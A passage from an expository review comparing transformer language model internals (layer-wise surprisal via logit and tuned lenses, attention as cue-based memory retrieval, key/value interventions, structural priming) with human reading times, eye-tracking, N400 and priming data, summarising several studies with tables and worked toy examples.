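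The tuned lens has its own bias, because it is trained to match the last layer's prediction. It shows how much of that prediction a simple learned transformation can recover from an earlier layer, which may be more than the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

### Early layers and fast measures

Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 21 of their models, which ranged from 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and the tuned lens to the 14 that had trained lenses available. They measured how well surprisal from each layer predicted the data in 15 datasets, then divided the layers into fifths and averaged the scores across models within each fifth. The table shows a selection of the results, as the improvement in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000.

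| Texts and measure | Lens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | logit | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | logit | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | logit | 34.84 | 35.39 | 31.97 | 23.08 | 9.75 |
| ZuCo, N400 | logit | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ZuCo, N400 | tuned | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
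| Filler sentences, self-paced reading | logit | 7.37 | 12.11 | 15.31 | 15.82 | 15.75 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | logit | 8.93 | 8.07 | 8.44 | 8.98 | 12.01 |
| Filler sentences, Maze | logit | 4.72 | 2.99 | 7.53 | 35.86 | 83.16 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | logit | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | tuned | 11.31 | 6.12 | 16.19 | 29.49 | 37.11 |
| Wlotko and Federmeier, N400 | logit | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

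The Natural Stories results are the best evidence for the analogy, because people read the same stories in both tasks, so differences between texts cannot explain the results. From the first fifth of the layers to the last, predictive power falls by 70 per cent for self-paced reading and rises almost twentyfold for the Maze task. The ZuCo data contain eye movements and EEG recorded from the same people at the same time, and the N400 again fits a deeper layer than gaze duration does. But surprisal barely predicts the N400 there at any depth, so the position of its peak means little.

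Other rows go against the analogy. For the filler sentences, which experimenters had mixed in with the ones they were studying, later layers fit all three measures best, including the two fast ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that these sentences may be more complex. For the UCL sentences, the first fifth of the layers fits the N400 best under the logit lens and the last fifth fits it best under the tuned lens, so whether the result supports the analogy depends on the lens. The best-fitting layers for ZuCo's N400 also differ between the two lenses, but only by one fifth of the layers. In Wlotko and Federmeier's 2012 data, the earliest layers fit the N400 best under both lenses, although the scores are again tiny.

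To test the overall pattern, Kuribayashi and colleagues ran a regression on 15,833 scores, one for each combination of dataset, model, layer and lens. Predictive power leaned significantly more towards later layers for the N400 and the Maze task than for gaze duration, but not for self-paced reading. The p-values were below 0.001, but they probably overstate the certainty because the scores are far from independent. Neighbouring layers of one model give similar surprisals, and all the scores for a dataset depend on the same human measurements.

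Kuribayashi and colleagues also ruled out word position as a confound. Researchers typically analyse the N400 only at the last word of a sentence, where readers may do extra work to wrap up its meaning, whereas reading times cover words throughout. When they restricted every measure to the ends of sentences and clauses, the N400 and the Maze task still fitted later layers than gaze duration did.

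However, the pattern did not extend to even slower responses. In an exploratory analysis of the UCL data, Kuribayashi and colleagues included the time readers spend on a word when they return to it, and the P600, a positive wave that comes after the N400. Neither showed the expected relationship with layer depth. If layer order corresponded to the stages of processing in general, these should have been among the clearest cases. The researchers accept that the relationship appears to hold mainly for the four established measures.

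### Depth as a measure of context

Layers also differ in how much of the preceding text affects their predictions. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared each layer's surprisal with that of a bigram model and with the final-layer surprisal of OPT-66B, their most accurate model. The deeper the layer, the less its surprisal resembled the bigram model's (r = −0.92 between depth and resemblance) and the more it resembled OPT-66B's (r = 0.95).

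This offers a simpler explanation of the Natural Stories results. Natural reading times track short word sequences, as Michaelov and Levy found, and early layers make roughly that kind of prediction. The Maze task makes readers relate each word to the sentence so far, so its times track predictions that use more context. Depth would then match how much context a task requires, and would be related to time only because using more context tends to take longer. Kuribayashi and colleagues connect the advantage of early layers to the limits of human memory. They also found that using the best inner layer instead of the last one improved the fit most for long and infrequent words, which large models predict too confidently.

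Hard sentences help separate the two explanations because they make readers use more context without changing the task. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that best estimate people's difficulty with ambiguous English sentences. Later layers did better than earlier ones, the reverse of the result for natural reading, but they still underestimated the difficulty. The researchers conclude that people rely on fairly weak predictions when reading is easy and use context more fully when the structure is hard.

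Self-paced reading matches early layers for one kind of sentence and late layers for another, which complicates the analogy between layers and time. The difference could arise because self-paced reading isn't equally fast in both cases. Someone stuck at "remained" presses the key hundreds of milliseconds later than usual, so the reading time may include later stages of processing. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the analogy harder to refute, because researchers would have to know how long a response took before they could tell which layers it should match.

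### Predicting reading times from whole states

A lens reduces each layer's state to one number, the surprisal of the next word. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) instead used the whole state as a predictor. Their main model, mGPT, has 24 layers with 2,048 numbers in each state, and they fitted a regression that could give each number its own weight. To guard against overfitting, they penalised large weights and tested the regressions on held-out texts.

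They used eye-tracking data from the English Provo corpus and from the English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish parts of MECO, a collection in which people read short encyclopaedic texts in their own language. The measures were first fixation duration, gaze duration and total reading time, which includes any later returns to the word. The table shows how much surprisal and the best layer's state each reduced the squared prediction error relative to a baseline regression, in squared milliseconds. The best layer's number is in brackets.

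| Data | Gaze duration: surprisal | Gaze duration: best state | Total time: surprisal | Total time: best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Provo) | 40 | 57 (2) | 291 | 198 (2) |
| English (MECO) | 51 | 140 (5) | 605 | 915 (3) |
| Greek | 276 | 159 (24) | 1,080 | 914 (24) |
| Hebrew | 51 | 21 (1) | 622 | 1,432 (2) |
| Russian | 89 | 4 (2) | 620 | 438 (24) |
| Turkish | 187 | −14 (24) | 1,643 | 973 (3) |

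Tsipidi and colleagues conclude that early layers predict early reading measures better than surprisal does, while surprisal better predicts total reading time. The early-layer advantage holds for first fixations in every language but Turkish. For gaze duration it holds only in English, and in Provo neither predictor beat the baseline at their strict significance threshold of 0.001. Surprisal was the better predictor of total reading time in four of the six datasets, but not in Hebrew or the English part of MECO.

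They see the advantage of early layers as a possible sign that model depth corresponds to the stages of reading. But that would also require deeper layers to fit slower measures, and for total reading time the best state was still in the second or third layer in four datasets. When Tsipidi and colleagues applied the logit lens to mGPT, however, surprisal from layer 23 or 24 predicted gaze duration best in all six datasets. The best layer for predicting gaze duration from the same model is therefore near the bottom or near the top, depending on whether researchers use the layer's state or the surprisal computed from it. Tsipidi and colleagues advise caution about this contrast, because it may reflect how easily a regression can use the numbers in a state as much as what the state contains.

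Early states might also do well for a less interesting reason. The first layers are closest to the word itself, so a regression on their 2,048 numbers can identify individual words that people tend to look at for longer. That would need no prediction and perhaps no training. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, cite work by Lin and colleagues in which untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit of such state-based predictors. Tsipidi and colleagues lacked the resources to run untrained versions of their models. They scrambled the reading times instead, and the predictions got worse. This shows that the states carry real information about reading times, but not that the model had to learn it.

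### Changes of preference within a forward pass

A researcher can also follow one prediction through all the layers and check whether it changes most on the items that people find hard. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, did this with 18 language models and two image-recognition transformers. They focused on questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but many people think first of Chicago.

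At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate the log-odds of the right answer, that is, its log probability minus that of the wrong one. They defined two measures of how these odds change:

- Change of mind is how far the odds recover from the point at which they most favour the wrong answer, counting only the recovery up to even odds.
- Time to decision is the layer from which the model favours the right answer all the way to the end.

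If the log-odds in a four-layer model are −1, −3, 0.5 and 2, the strongest preference for the wrong answer is 3, at layer 2. The model ends up favouring the right answer, so the change of mind is 3 and the time to decision is layer 3. If the final log-odds were −1 instead, the change of mind would be 2 and the time to decision would be the last layer by definition.

The study covered six domains:

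| Domain | Example or task | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | Type the capital of Illinois | 56 people; accuracy, time and corrections while typing |
| Capitals, recognition | Choose between Springfield and Chicago | 41 people; accuracy and time |
| Animal categories | Is a whale a mammal or a fish? | 108 people; accuracy, time and path of the mouse |
| Gender bias | The carpenter is somebody's grandmother; man or woman? | None |
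| Syllogisms | Does the conclusion follow, believable or not? | Accuracy and time |
| Object recognition | Name the object in a distorted image | Accuracy and time |

In the five text domains, the models generally took longer to settle on the right answer when there was a tempting wrong one. The shift from the wrong answer to the right one was also generally larger, except for gender bias and syllogisms. When recalling capitals, the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 favoured the bigger city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the bigger city throughout, and the largest, Llama-3.1 with 405 billion parameters, favoured the capital throughout. Shifts were largest in middle-sized models.

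Despite the resemblance, the model's change of preference differs from a garden path in its cause. Readers revise their first reading of a garden-path sentence because of a later word, whereas the model in Hu and colleagues' experiment has the whole question from the start. Early layers may simply reflect how often a city is mentioned in connection with Illinois, with later layers bringing in the fact that the question is about capitals.

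To test whether such changes help to predict human behaviour, Hu and colleagues first fitted a regression with four measures of the final prediction: its uncertainty, the rank and log probability of the right answer, and the log-odds. They then added one measure of change at a time, such as change of mind, time to decision or the layer at which uncertainty drops fastest. In many cases, the added measure helped to predict accuracy, response times and the details of typing and mouse movements. Adding measures of change also helped when the baseline used the middle layer instead of the last one, and it helped with the image models too.

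The size of the gain is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues count any Bayes factor above 1 as an improvement, but a common convention is to take a result seriously only if the factor is at least 3. They tested many combinations of model, measure and human response, and many of the measures, used alone, explained almost none of the variation in people's responses. None of the tasks measured reading. The study makes it plausible that both people and models go through more intermediate steps when a question has a tempting wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the steps are the same.

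### Whether depth can stand for time

A transformer uses all its layers for every token, whether a reader would linger on the word or skip it. This is the most obvious difference between depth and time. Hu and colleagues reply that the amount of useful work can still vary. If a prediction has settled by layer 10, the later layers run but change little. Engineers use this to save computing time by stopping a model once an intermediate prediction is good enough, a technique called early exiting. Depth would correspond to a real duration in a model that stops early, but the models in these studies always ran every layer.

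Information in a transformer also flows only from lower layers to higher ones. In Tsipidi and colleagues' formulation, each layer's state depends only on the states one layer below, for the current token and the ones before it. When the model reaches "butter", layer 3 therefore cannot use anything that layer 20 computed about the earlier word "bread". By contrast, a reader nearing the end of a sentence has already understood its beginning, and that understanding can affect even fast responses, such as the first look at a new word or whether the eyes land on it at all. The analogy between layers and the time course of reading may hold for a single word, but it fails over a sentence, because an early layer has only shallow information about every word in it.

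Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing only overall features of the two processes, such as how long a preference takes to become stable, rather than matching particular layers with particular moments. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves out the order of stages, which was the point of the original analogy.

The evidence also depends on the lens. Kuribayashi and colleagues found generally consistent patterns with both lenses, and Hu and colleagues report similar results for the models on which they could use both. However, the two lenses do not fully agree on the UCL data. Riccio and Maturo also report that a later version of the paper by Belrose and colleagues describes the released tuned lenses as severely undertrained, so they are not a reliable standard.

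Finally, researchers who choose the best layer after seeing the results give themselves more chances of a good fit. This matters most for the claim that inner layers remove the disadvantage of large models, because large models tend to have more layers to choose from. Kuribayashi and colleagues reply that good layers are common. For most of their models with a billion or more parameters, around 80 per cent of the inner layers predicted reading times better than the best last layer in the same model family, so a lucky choice is an unlikely explanation for most models. The smaller Pythia models are an exception. On one set of gaze durations, no inner layer of the one-billion-parameter version predicted better than the family's best last layer.

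Riccio and Maturo ran a stricter test, in which they chose the best layer on one part of the data and measured its predictive power on another. They also tested the analogy word by word. If depth corresponds to time, a word whose surprisal settles late in the model should take longer to read than an equally surprising word whose surprisal settles early. They measured this with what they call resolution depth:

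resolution depth = sum over layers of (relative depth × change in surprisal) ÷ sum of the changes

Each change counts by its size, whether surprisal goes up or down, and its relative depth is the midpoint of its step. Suppose one word's surprisal starts at 10 bits and is 4, 3, 2 and 2 bits after four successive layers, while another's starts at 10 and is 10, 9, 8 and 2. Both end at 2 bits, but the first word has a resolution depth of 0.22 and the second has one of 0.78.

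Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on eight English reading datasets with 81,957 words in all. Their regression controlled for the final surprisal, the total change in surprisal, the model's uncertainty and the surprisal from the best single layer. Words with a greater resolution depth, and the words right after them, took longer to read. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not produce it, so it depends on something that develops from layer to layer in a trained model.

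The effect is very small, with resolution depth improving the prediction of new data by about 2 per cent as much as surprisal did. For GPT-2 the gain came almost entirely from one dataset, and for Pythia from another. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible ones, the average gain was not significant (p = 0.37). Comparing the true layer order with shuffled orders gave a more consistent result, positive in seven of the eight datasets. With the logit lens, almost no effect remained once they left out the state before the first layer and calculated all the control measures with the same lens.

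Among equally surprising words, those that settle late tend to be short, common words such as "and", "in" and "to". Riccio and Maturo suggest that the wider context determines these words but the nearby text does not. People might read them more slowly because they take more work to predict, as the analogy with time would require. But a reader's probabilities could also lie between those of the early and late layers, in which case the path through the layers only gives a better estimate of surprisal. Riccio and Maturo propose deciding between these explanations with experiments on words that are equally probable but need different amounts of computation to predict.

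## Attention and memory retrieval

Some words are hard to read because of what the reader has to remember. To understand a verb, for example, the reader has to recall its subject, which may be a dozen words back. Surprisal does not account well for this kind of difficulty, and GPT-2 still failed to account for most of it after further training on reading times. Psycholinguists explain these cases with a separate theory called cue-based retrieval. Its account of how readers find an earlier word is much like a transformer's attention, and several research groups have tested how far the resemblance goes.

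### How similar words interfere

Van Dyke and Lewis proposed cue-based retrieval in 2003. On this theory, readers can keep only one to three items in focus and have to fetch anything else from working memory. The current word supplies cues, which the reader compares with the features of everything in memory at once. The reader then retrieves the best match. If other items match some of the cues, retrieval takes longer or goes wrong, an effect psycholinguists call similarity-based interference.

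Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, illustrate this with an experiment that Van Dyke reported in 2002. People read one of two versions of a sentence:

- ... the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse was complaining ...
- ... the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining ...

At "was complaining", the reader needs an animate noun that is a subject. "Resident" meets both requirements. "Warehouse" is inanimate, and it is a subject only in the second version, as the subject of "was dangerous". People read "was complaining" more slowly in that version, even though "warehouse" makes no sense as the subject of "complaining".

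Lewis and Vasishth turned the theory into a computer model in 2005, using a general model of human thought called ACT-R. In ACT-R, each item in memory has an activation, and a less active item takes longer to retrieve:

activation of an item = base level + sum over cues of (weight of the cue × strength of its link to the item)

The cues share a fixed total weight, and the link from a cue gets weaker as the cue matches more items:

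strength = maximum strength − ln(number of items that match the cue)

Suppose the maximum link strength is 2, the base level is 0, and the cues "subject" and "animate" each have a weight of ½. If "resident" is the only match for each cue, its activation is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. If "warehouse" is also a subject, the strength of the link from "subject" to "resident" falls to 2 − ln 2 ≈ 1.31, and the activation of "resident" drops to about 1.65.

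Interference can also make reading faster. Readers slow down at "are" in the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinet are on the table", but they slow down less if "cabinet" is changed to "cabinets", an effect called agreement attraction. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, adopt the explanation that readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake. Because it matches the plural verb, they don't notice the error or spend time trying to fix it.

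### Attention as retrieval

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, proposed that attention could serve as a model of this process. For each attention head, the calculation is:

score of an earlier word = (query of the current word · key of the earlier word) ÷ √d

weight of an earlier word = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all the words

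output = sum over the words of (weight × value)

The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers of two vectors and adding up the results, and d is the length of the vectors. The parts line up with the theory as follows:

| Cue-based retrieval | Attention |
|---|---|
| Cues from the current word | Query |
| Features of an item in memory | Key |
| Activation of the item | Attention weight |
| Retrieved content | Mixture of values |

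A toy head shows how a similar noun draws weight away from the right one. Its vectors have four numbers, so √d is 2. The first number stands for "subject", the second for "animate", and the other two are zero. The query of "was complaining" is (4, 4, 0, 0), and the key of "resident" is (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives a score of 8 ÷ 2 = 4. The key of "warehouse" is all zeros in the first version of Van Dyke's sentence and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the second. With "dangerous" as the only other word, the weights are:

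| Word | Score, "living near" version | Weight | Score, "said that" version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resident | 4 | 0.965 | 4 | 0.867 |
| warehouse | 0 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.117 |
| dangerous | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.016 |

Ryu and Lewis measured the spread of the weights by their entropy:

attention entropy = −sum over the words of (weight × log₂ weight)

The entropy is 0.867 × 0.21 + 0.117 × 3.09 + 0.016 × 5.98 = 0.64 bits for the "said that" version and 0.26 bits for the "living near" version. If higher entropy means harder retrieval, the head predicts the slowdown that Van Dyke found. Unlike in ACT-R, the match between "resident" and the cues in the head is as good as before, and the competition comes entirely from the weights having to sum to 1.

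Entropy measures how widely the attention weights are spread, but not which words receive them. If "resident" and "warehouse" exchanged weights, the entropy would stay the same, although the head would favour the wrong noun. This matters for agreement attraction because the explanation depends on which noun the reader retrieves.

One attraction of the proposal is that a transformer learns its queries and keys while learning to predict words, whereas builders of cue-based models traditionally pick a few features by hand, such as "subject" or "singular". In GPT-2, Ryu and Lewis found attention heads that tended to attend from verbs to their subjects, and the attention weights in one of them fitted the interference account. GPT-2's surprisal also predicted that people read ungrammatical verbs faster after a matching noun. The evidence from the heads is only correlational.

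Later results on agreement attraction are less clear. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) report mixed results in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) adapts the entropy measure to several languages, but it uses attention weights from bidirectional models like BERT, so attention at the verb can draw on words that a reader hasn't reached yet.

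### One retrieval per word

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each performs a retrieval, the model makes 144 retrievals at every word, while Lewis and Vasishth aimed for one or two in their model. It is also unclear which heads to measure. To avoid both problems, Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network, which passes a running state from word to word, and gave it a single attention head. They chose a simple type of network that is poor at carrying information over long distances, so that it would have to rely on the head.

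They trained 15 copies of the model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and also trained ten of them to predict each word's grammatical category. At the verb, the attention head gave its largest weight to the subject more often than chance, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

The main test used sentences from a 2022 study by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg. People memorised a verb, saw the beginning of a sentence and judged whether the verb could continue it. "Cuts" is a bad continuation of "The drawer with the handle really", but people accepted it more often when the sentence mentioned a knife instead of a handle. They also made the familiar agreement errors, and when a noun matched the verb in both meaning and number, the two effects roughly added up.

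Timkey and Linzen predicted the rate of correct rejections from the share of attention that went to the subject:

relative attention = weight of subject ÷ (weight of subject + weight of other noun)

Relative attention reproduced both kinds of attraction, from number and from meaning, and the way they add up. Its values matched human judgements less closely. With no misleading noun, people rejected the bad verb 75 to 90 per cent of the time, but relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56, barely above an even split. Meaning also had a smaller effect than number on relative attention, while in people the two effects were about equal.

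The experiment supports the idea that a system limited to one retrieval per word can show human-like interference. It does not show that this limit causes the interference, because GPT-2's surprisal also followed the human pattern, and GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. In GPT-2, however, one head showed attraction by number but not by meaning, and another showed the reverse. Timkey and Linzen also trained copies of their model without a working attention head. These copies predicted text worse, so the head contributes to prediction, but the link between its weights and the attraction effects remains correlational.

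### Words or phrases in memory

Timkey and Linzen's network stores one item per word, but cue-based theories usually assume that readers store phrases. Yoshida and colleagues compared the two kinds of memory using an ordinary transformer and a Transformer Grammar, which generates a sentence together with its syntax tree. When a phrase ends, the Transformer Grammar compresses it into one vector, and later words can attend to that vector but not to the individual words in the phrase.

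Both models had 252 million parameters and were trained on the same 42 million tokens of newspaper text. The researchers measured attention entropy in the top layer with a correction that Oh and Schuler introduced for natural text. This correction leaves out each word's attention weight on itself and divides the entropy by the maximum possible for that number of words. In the toy example, the maximum for three words is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the two values become 0.16 and 0.40.

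They then tested whether entropy helped predict 180 people's self-paced reading times for the Natural Stories texts. The baseline already included word length, the frequencies of short word sequences, surprisal from both models and the number of items the reader would have to hold in memory.

| Attention over | Gain in log-likelihood | Slowdown per standard deviation of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases (Transformer Grammar) | 96.3 | 2.9 ms |
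| Tokens (ordinary transformer) | 35.2 | 1.8 ms |

The slowdowns are small compared with the average reading time of 335 milliseconds, but each measure improved the predictions even when the other was already in the regression. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of memory and that phrases matter more. The Transformer Grammar was given the correct tree for every sentence, whereas readers have to work it out, but the results were similar when the researchers used several candidate trees from a parser. The researchers changed nothing inside the models, so this evidence is also correlational.

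Interference in Van Dyke's sentence is hard to explain with a memory made only of phrases. By the time a Transformer Grammar reaches "was complaining", it has compressed "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" into one vector, so "warehouse" is no longer a separate item that could compete with "resident". Any interference would have to come from within that vector, or from a second memory that still holds the individual words.

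### Exchanging keys and values

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested the roles of keys and values by intervening on them. They started from Tulving and Thomson's (1973) encoding specificity principle, which holds that people remember something to the extent that the cues present at recall overlap with those present when they learned it. If keys do the matching and values hold the content, swapping keys should cause different failures from swapping values.

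The researchers took pairs of prompts of equal length that call for different answers and ran them through seven models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other prompt.

| Exchanged | Result |
|---|---|
| Values | The model gave the other prompt's answer in 50 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model |
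| Keys | Correct answers fell to about 30 to 40 per cent, without a switch to the other answer |
| Both | The model gave the other prompt's answer every time |

Dinh and colleagues compare the result for keys to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where the word is in memory but the search for it fails. The study provides causal evidence about the models but has no human data. Some of this evidence also follows from the arithmetic. If two prompts end in the same word and the exchange covers every layer, the last token starts from the same vector in both runs and attends to the same keys and values, so its final state must be identical. The result for values alone is more informative, because the model could have depended more on which words it attended to.

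In another experiment, the models had to continue memorised passages from well-known books. Dinh and colleagues set the keys of important words, such as "dormouse" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, to zero in selected heads. This generally harmed recall more than zeroing the keys of random words. They say this prevents other words from attending to the keywords, but a key of zeros gives a score of 0, and a word with that score still receives some weight. In the toy example, "dangerous" got 1.6 per cent of the weight, and it would have got more if the other scores had been negative.

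The model and the reader also use different kinds of memory. A model reciting *Alice* draws on what it learned in training, whereas a reader looking for the subject of "was complaining" needs a word from a few seconds ago. The experiment is therefore more relevant to cue-based retrieval in general than to how people process sentences.

### Illusions of coherence

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied interference across sentences in Dutch. In one of its short stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple, which is incoherent because she hasn't eaten one before. Eye-tracking experiments had shown that people read such a continuation faster if the story mentions an apple, even one that Megan did not eat. The word "again" seems to make readers look for an earlier event, and the uneaten apple partly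 matches.

The researchers gave these stories to six Dutch and four multilingual models. All ten showed the same order of surprisal in the Megan experiment, which had 36 sets of four stories. The table gives the average surprisal of the phrase corresponding to "an apple", in bits, for a large Dutch model (GEITje, 7 billion parameters) and a small one (GPT-Neo, 125 million).

| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Coherent | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
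|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| an apple | a pear | yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| a pear | an apple | no | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| a pear | a pear | no | 17.4 | 13.3 |

For GEITje, mentioning the uneaten apple lowers surprisal by almost 9 bits, which means the probability is over 400 times higher. GEITje's surprisal also predicted how long people looked at the words after "again". But once the regression included which fruits matched, GEITje's surprisal no longer contributed significantly in this experiment, while GPT-Neo's still did on two of three measures.

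A simpler process, a bias toward repeating words, could produce the same pattern. Language models raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the text, relevant or not, and "apple" appears in every version except the last. Takmaz and colleagues regard this tendency and the human illusion as two cases of retrieval by similarity. But a model that merely favors words already in the text would show the effect without searching for an earlier event.

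To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers compared the entropy of each head's attention at "again" in the two incoherent versions, using a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2. Some heads had higher entropy when the story mentioned an apple and others had lower entropy, so interference did not simply spread attention more widely. The researchers then switched off the 25 heads with the largest differences by setting their values to zero. Surprisal changed in the three versions that mention an apple and stayed the same in the fourth. Removing the same heads had similar effects in a second experiment with "again", but in an experiment with "too" it changed surprisal in every version.

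This is causal evidence that the 25 heads influence the model's predictions, but not that readers have anything similar. It also fits the simpler explanation that the heads copy earlier words. They would have nothing to copy when the story never mentions an apple, so removing them would leave surprisal unchanged. Stories that refer to the earlier apple only as "the fruit" would help distinguish copying from searching for the event.

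### Where attention and human memory differ

Even a single head differs from the theory, in which a reader retrieves one item, possibly the wrong one. The toy head always returns a mixture, with 87 per cent of the weight on "resident" and 12 per cent on "warehouse". Timkey and Linzen treat the weights as the probabilities of retrieving each item. That could give the right average over many readings, but the head would still return both nouns in a single reading, where the theory predicts only one.

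The stored items don't fade either, whereas activation in Lewis and Vasishth's model decays with time. Researchers can add decay by subtracting a penalty proportional to distance from each score. In the "said that" version, "resident" is eight words before the second "was" and "warehouse" is three words before it. With a penalty of 0.25 per word, the weight of "resident" falls from 0.87 to 0.63 and that of "warehouse" rises from 0.12 to 0.30, so decay makes the interference worse.

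*Beyond Static and Linear* compared this penalty with other limits on attention, using models with two or four layers and three sets of training text. Some of the limits depended on which words came in between rather than how many. In one, each intervening word multiplies the influence of everything before it by a factor calculated from that word. In another, called stick-breaking attention, a word that matches the query well leaves less attention for the words before it. The study tested how well the models' surprisals predicted reading times in six English datasets.

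No limit improved the predictions significantly over an ordinary transformer. The distance penalty, which had helped in earlier studies, did better in only two of the six combinations of model size and training text. Limits that depend on the intervening words ranked first in five of the six, which slightly favours interference over decay. But similarity-based interference depends on how well an intervening word matches the query, and only stick-breaking attention takes that match into account. *Beyond Static and Linear* measures these limits only through surprisal, so it does not test whether the attention weights track retrieval. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, transformers with fading memory learned language better but predicted reading times worse.

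Cue-based retrieval is not a settled account of human memory, either. Yadav, Smith and Vasishth (2021), in *Is similarity-based interference caused by lossy compression*, found that models assuming readers have an imperfect memory of the sentence fit data on subject–verb agreement better than the existing cue-based model. If they are right, some errors occur because the reader has stored the wrong features, not because the reader retrieved the wrong item from an accurate memory. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) reports that recurrent models match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension, so transformers' success at this is not specific evidence for retrieval by attention.

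An attention weight does not necessarily show how much the model uses a word. The head multiplies each word's weight by its value, so a word with a weight of 0.12 and a large value can contribute more than a word with a weight of 0.87 and a small value. Yoshida and colleagues allowed for this by including the size of the values in their weights. They could not correct for later layers, which may ignore a head's output. In the upper layers, the state of each word also contains information from the words before it, so a head that attends to "dangerous" may be retrieving information about the resident.

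A researcher could test whether attention matters for interference by blocking attention from "was complaining" to "warehouse" in Van Dyke's "said that" sentence, only in the heads that link verbs to subjects, and leaving everything else in place. If competition in those heads makes the verb harder to predict, the verb's surprisal should fall towards its level in the "living near" version. If the surprisal does not fall, the spread of those heads' attention weights is a poor explanation of the difficulty, even if it correlates well with reading times.

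## Priming and the swapping of internal states

In structural priming, people who have just heard "The teacher gave the book to the student" become more likely to describe a new picture with a sentence like "The girl is handing a present to her friend". Psycholinguists call the first sentence the prime and the second the target. Kathryn Bock demonstrated the effect in speakers in 1986. Later experiments found that it also occurs in comprehension, with people processing a sentence more easily if they have just encountered another with the same structure.

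Much of this research uses the prepositional dative ("gave the book to the student") and the double-object dative ("gave the student the book"), two English constructions that can describe the same event.

### What priming shows about people

If the target repeats none of the prime's nouns or verbs, memory for those words cannot explain priming. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) reviews experiments in which priming did not depend on repeated function words such as "to" either. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) cites evidence that sentences with odd meanings prime about as strongly as well-formed ones. Researchers usually conclude that people represent the prime and the target in a form more abstract than their words.

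Priming doesn't reveal what that form is. "Gave the book to the student" puts the thing before the person, and "gave the student the book" puts the person first. A speaker who merely tended to repeat that order would show the same effect without representing any grammatical structure. To rule this out, experimenters need primes that share the target's order but not its grammar, or the reverse.

There are two main accounts of how priming works, and both could be partly right. In the first, the prime's verb activates an abstract frame, which is easier to reuse while it stays active. This explains why priming is stronger when the target repeats the prime's verb, an effect called the lexical boost. In the second, priming is implicit learning. Listeners predict the structure of what they hear and adjust their expectations after each error, so a surprising structure causes a larger adjustment.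 This explains the inverse frequency effect, in which rarer structures prime more strongly. The accounts differ on how long priming should last, since activation fades but a learned change should persist.

### Priming in language models

The standard test in a language model compares the probability of the same target after two primes:

priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

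Suppose the natural log probability of "A chef showed the guest the menu" is −30 after a double-object prime and −31 after a prepositional one. The priming effect is the difference, 1, which means the sentence is about 2.7 times as probable after the matching prime.

In 2024, Jumelet and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 and several models with seven billion parameters, using 15,000 sentence pairs in each condition. When prime and target had no words in common, the models were less consistent than people, who generally show priming for both datives. Only 26 to 38 per cent of the items showed a positive effect for both. A strong effect for one dative tended to accompany a weak or negative effect for the other, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77.

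Part of that correlation follows from the formula. Both versions of the target begin with "A chef showed the", so any boost that a double-object prime gives to those words raises the measured priming effect for one version and lowers it by the same amount for the other. Counting only the words from the point where the versions diverge weakened the correlation in one model from −0.76 to −0.52.

Repeating words made priming stronger and more balanced. Repeating a noun made only that noun easier to predict, as simple copying would. Repeating a verb also made the nouns after it easier to predict, which suggests that the models had picked up whether a person or a thing should come first. But repeating a preposition made priming much stronger, unlike in people, so some of what looks like structural priming in models is probably repetition of "to". *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li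 and Sinclair, 2026) cites a later finding that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words.

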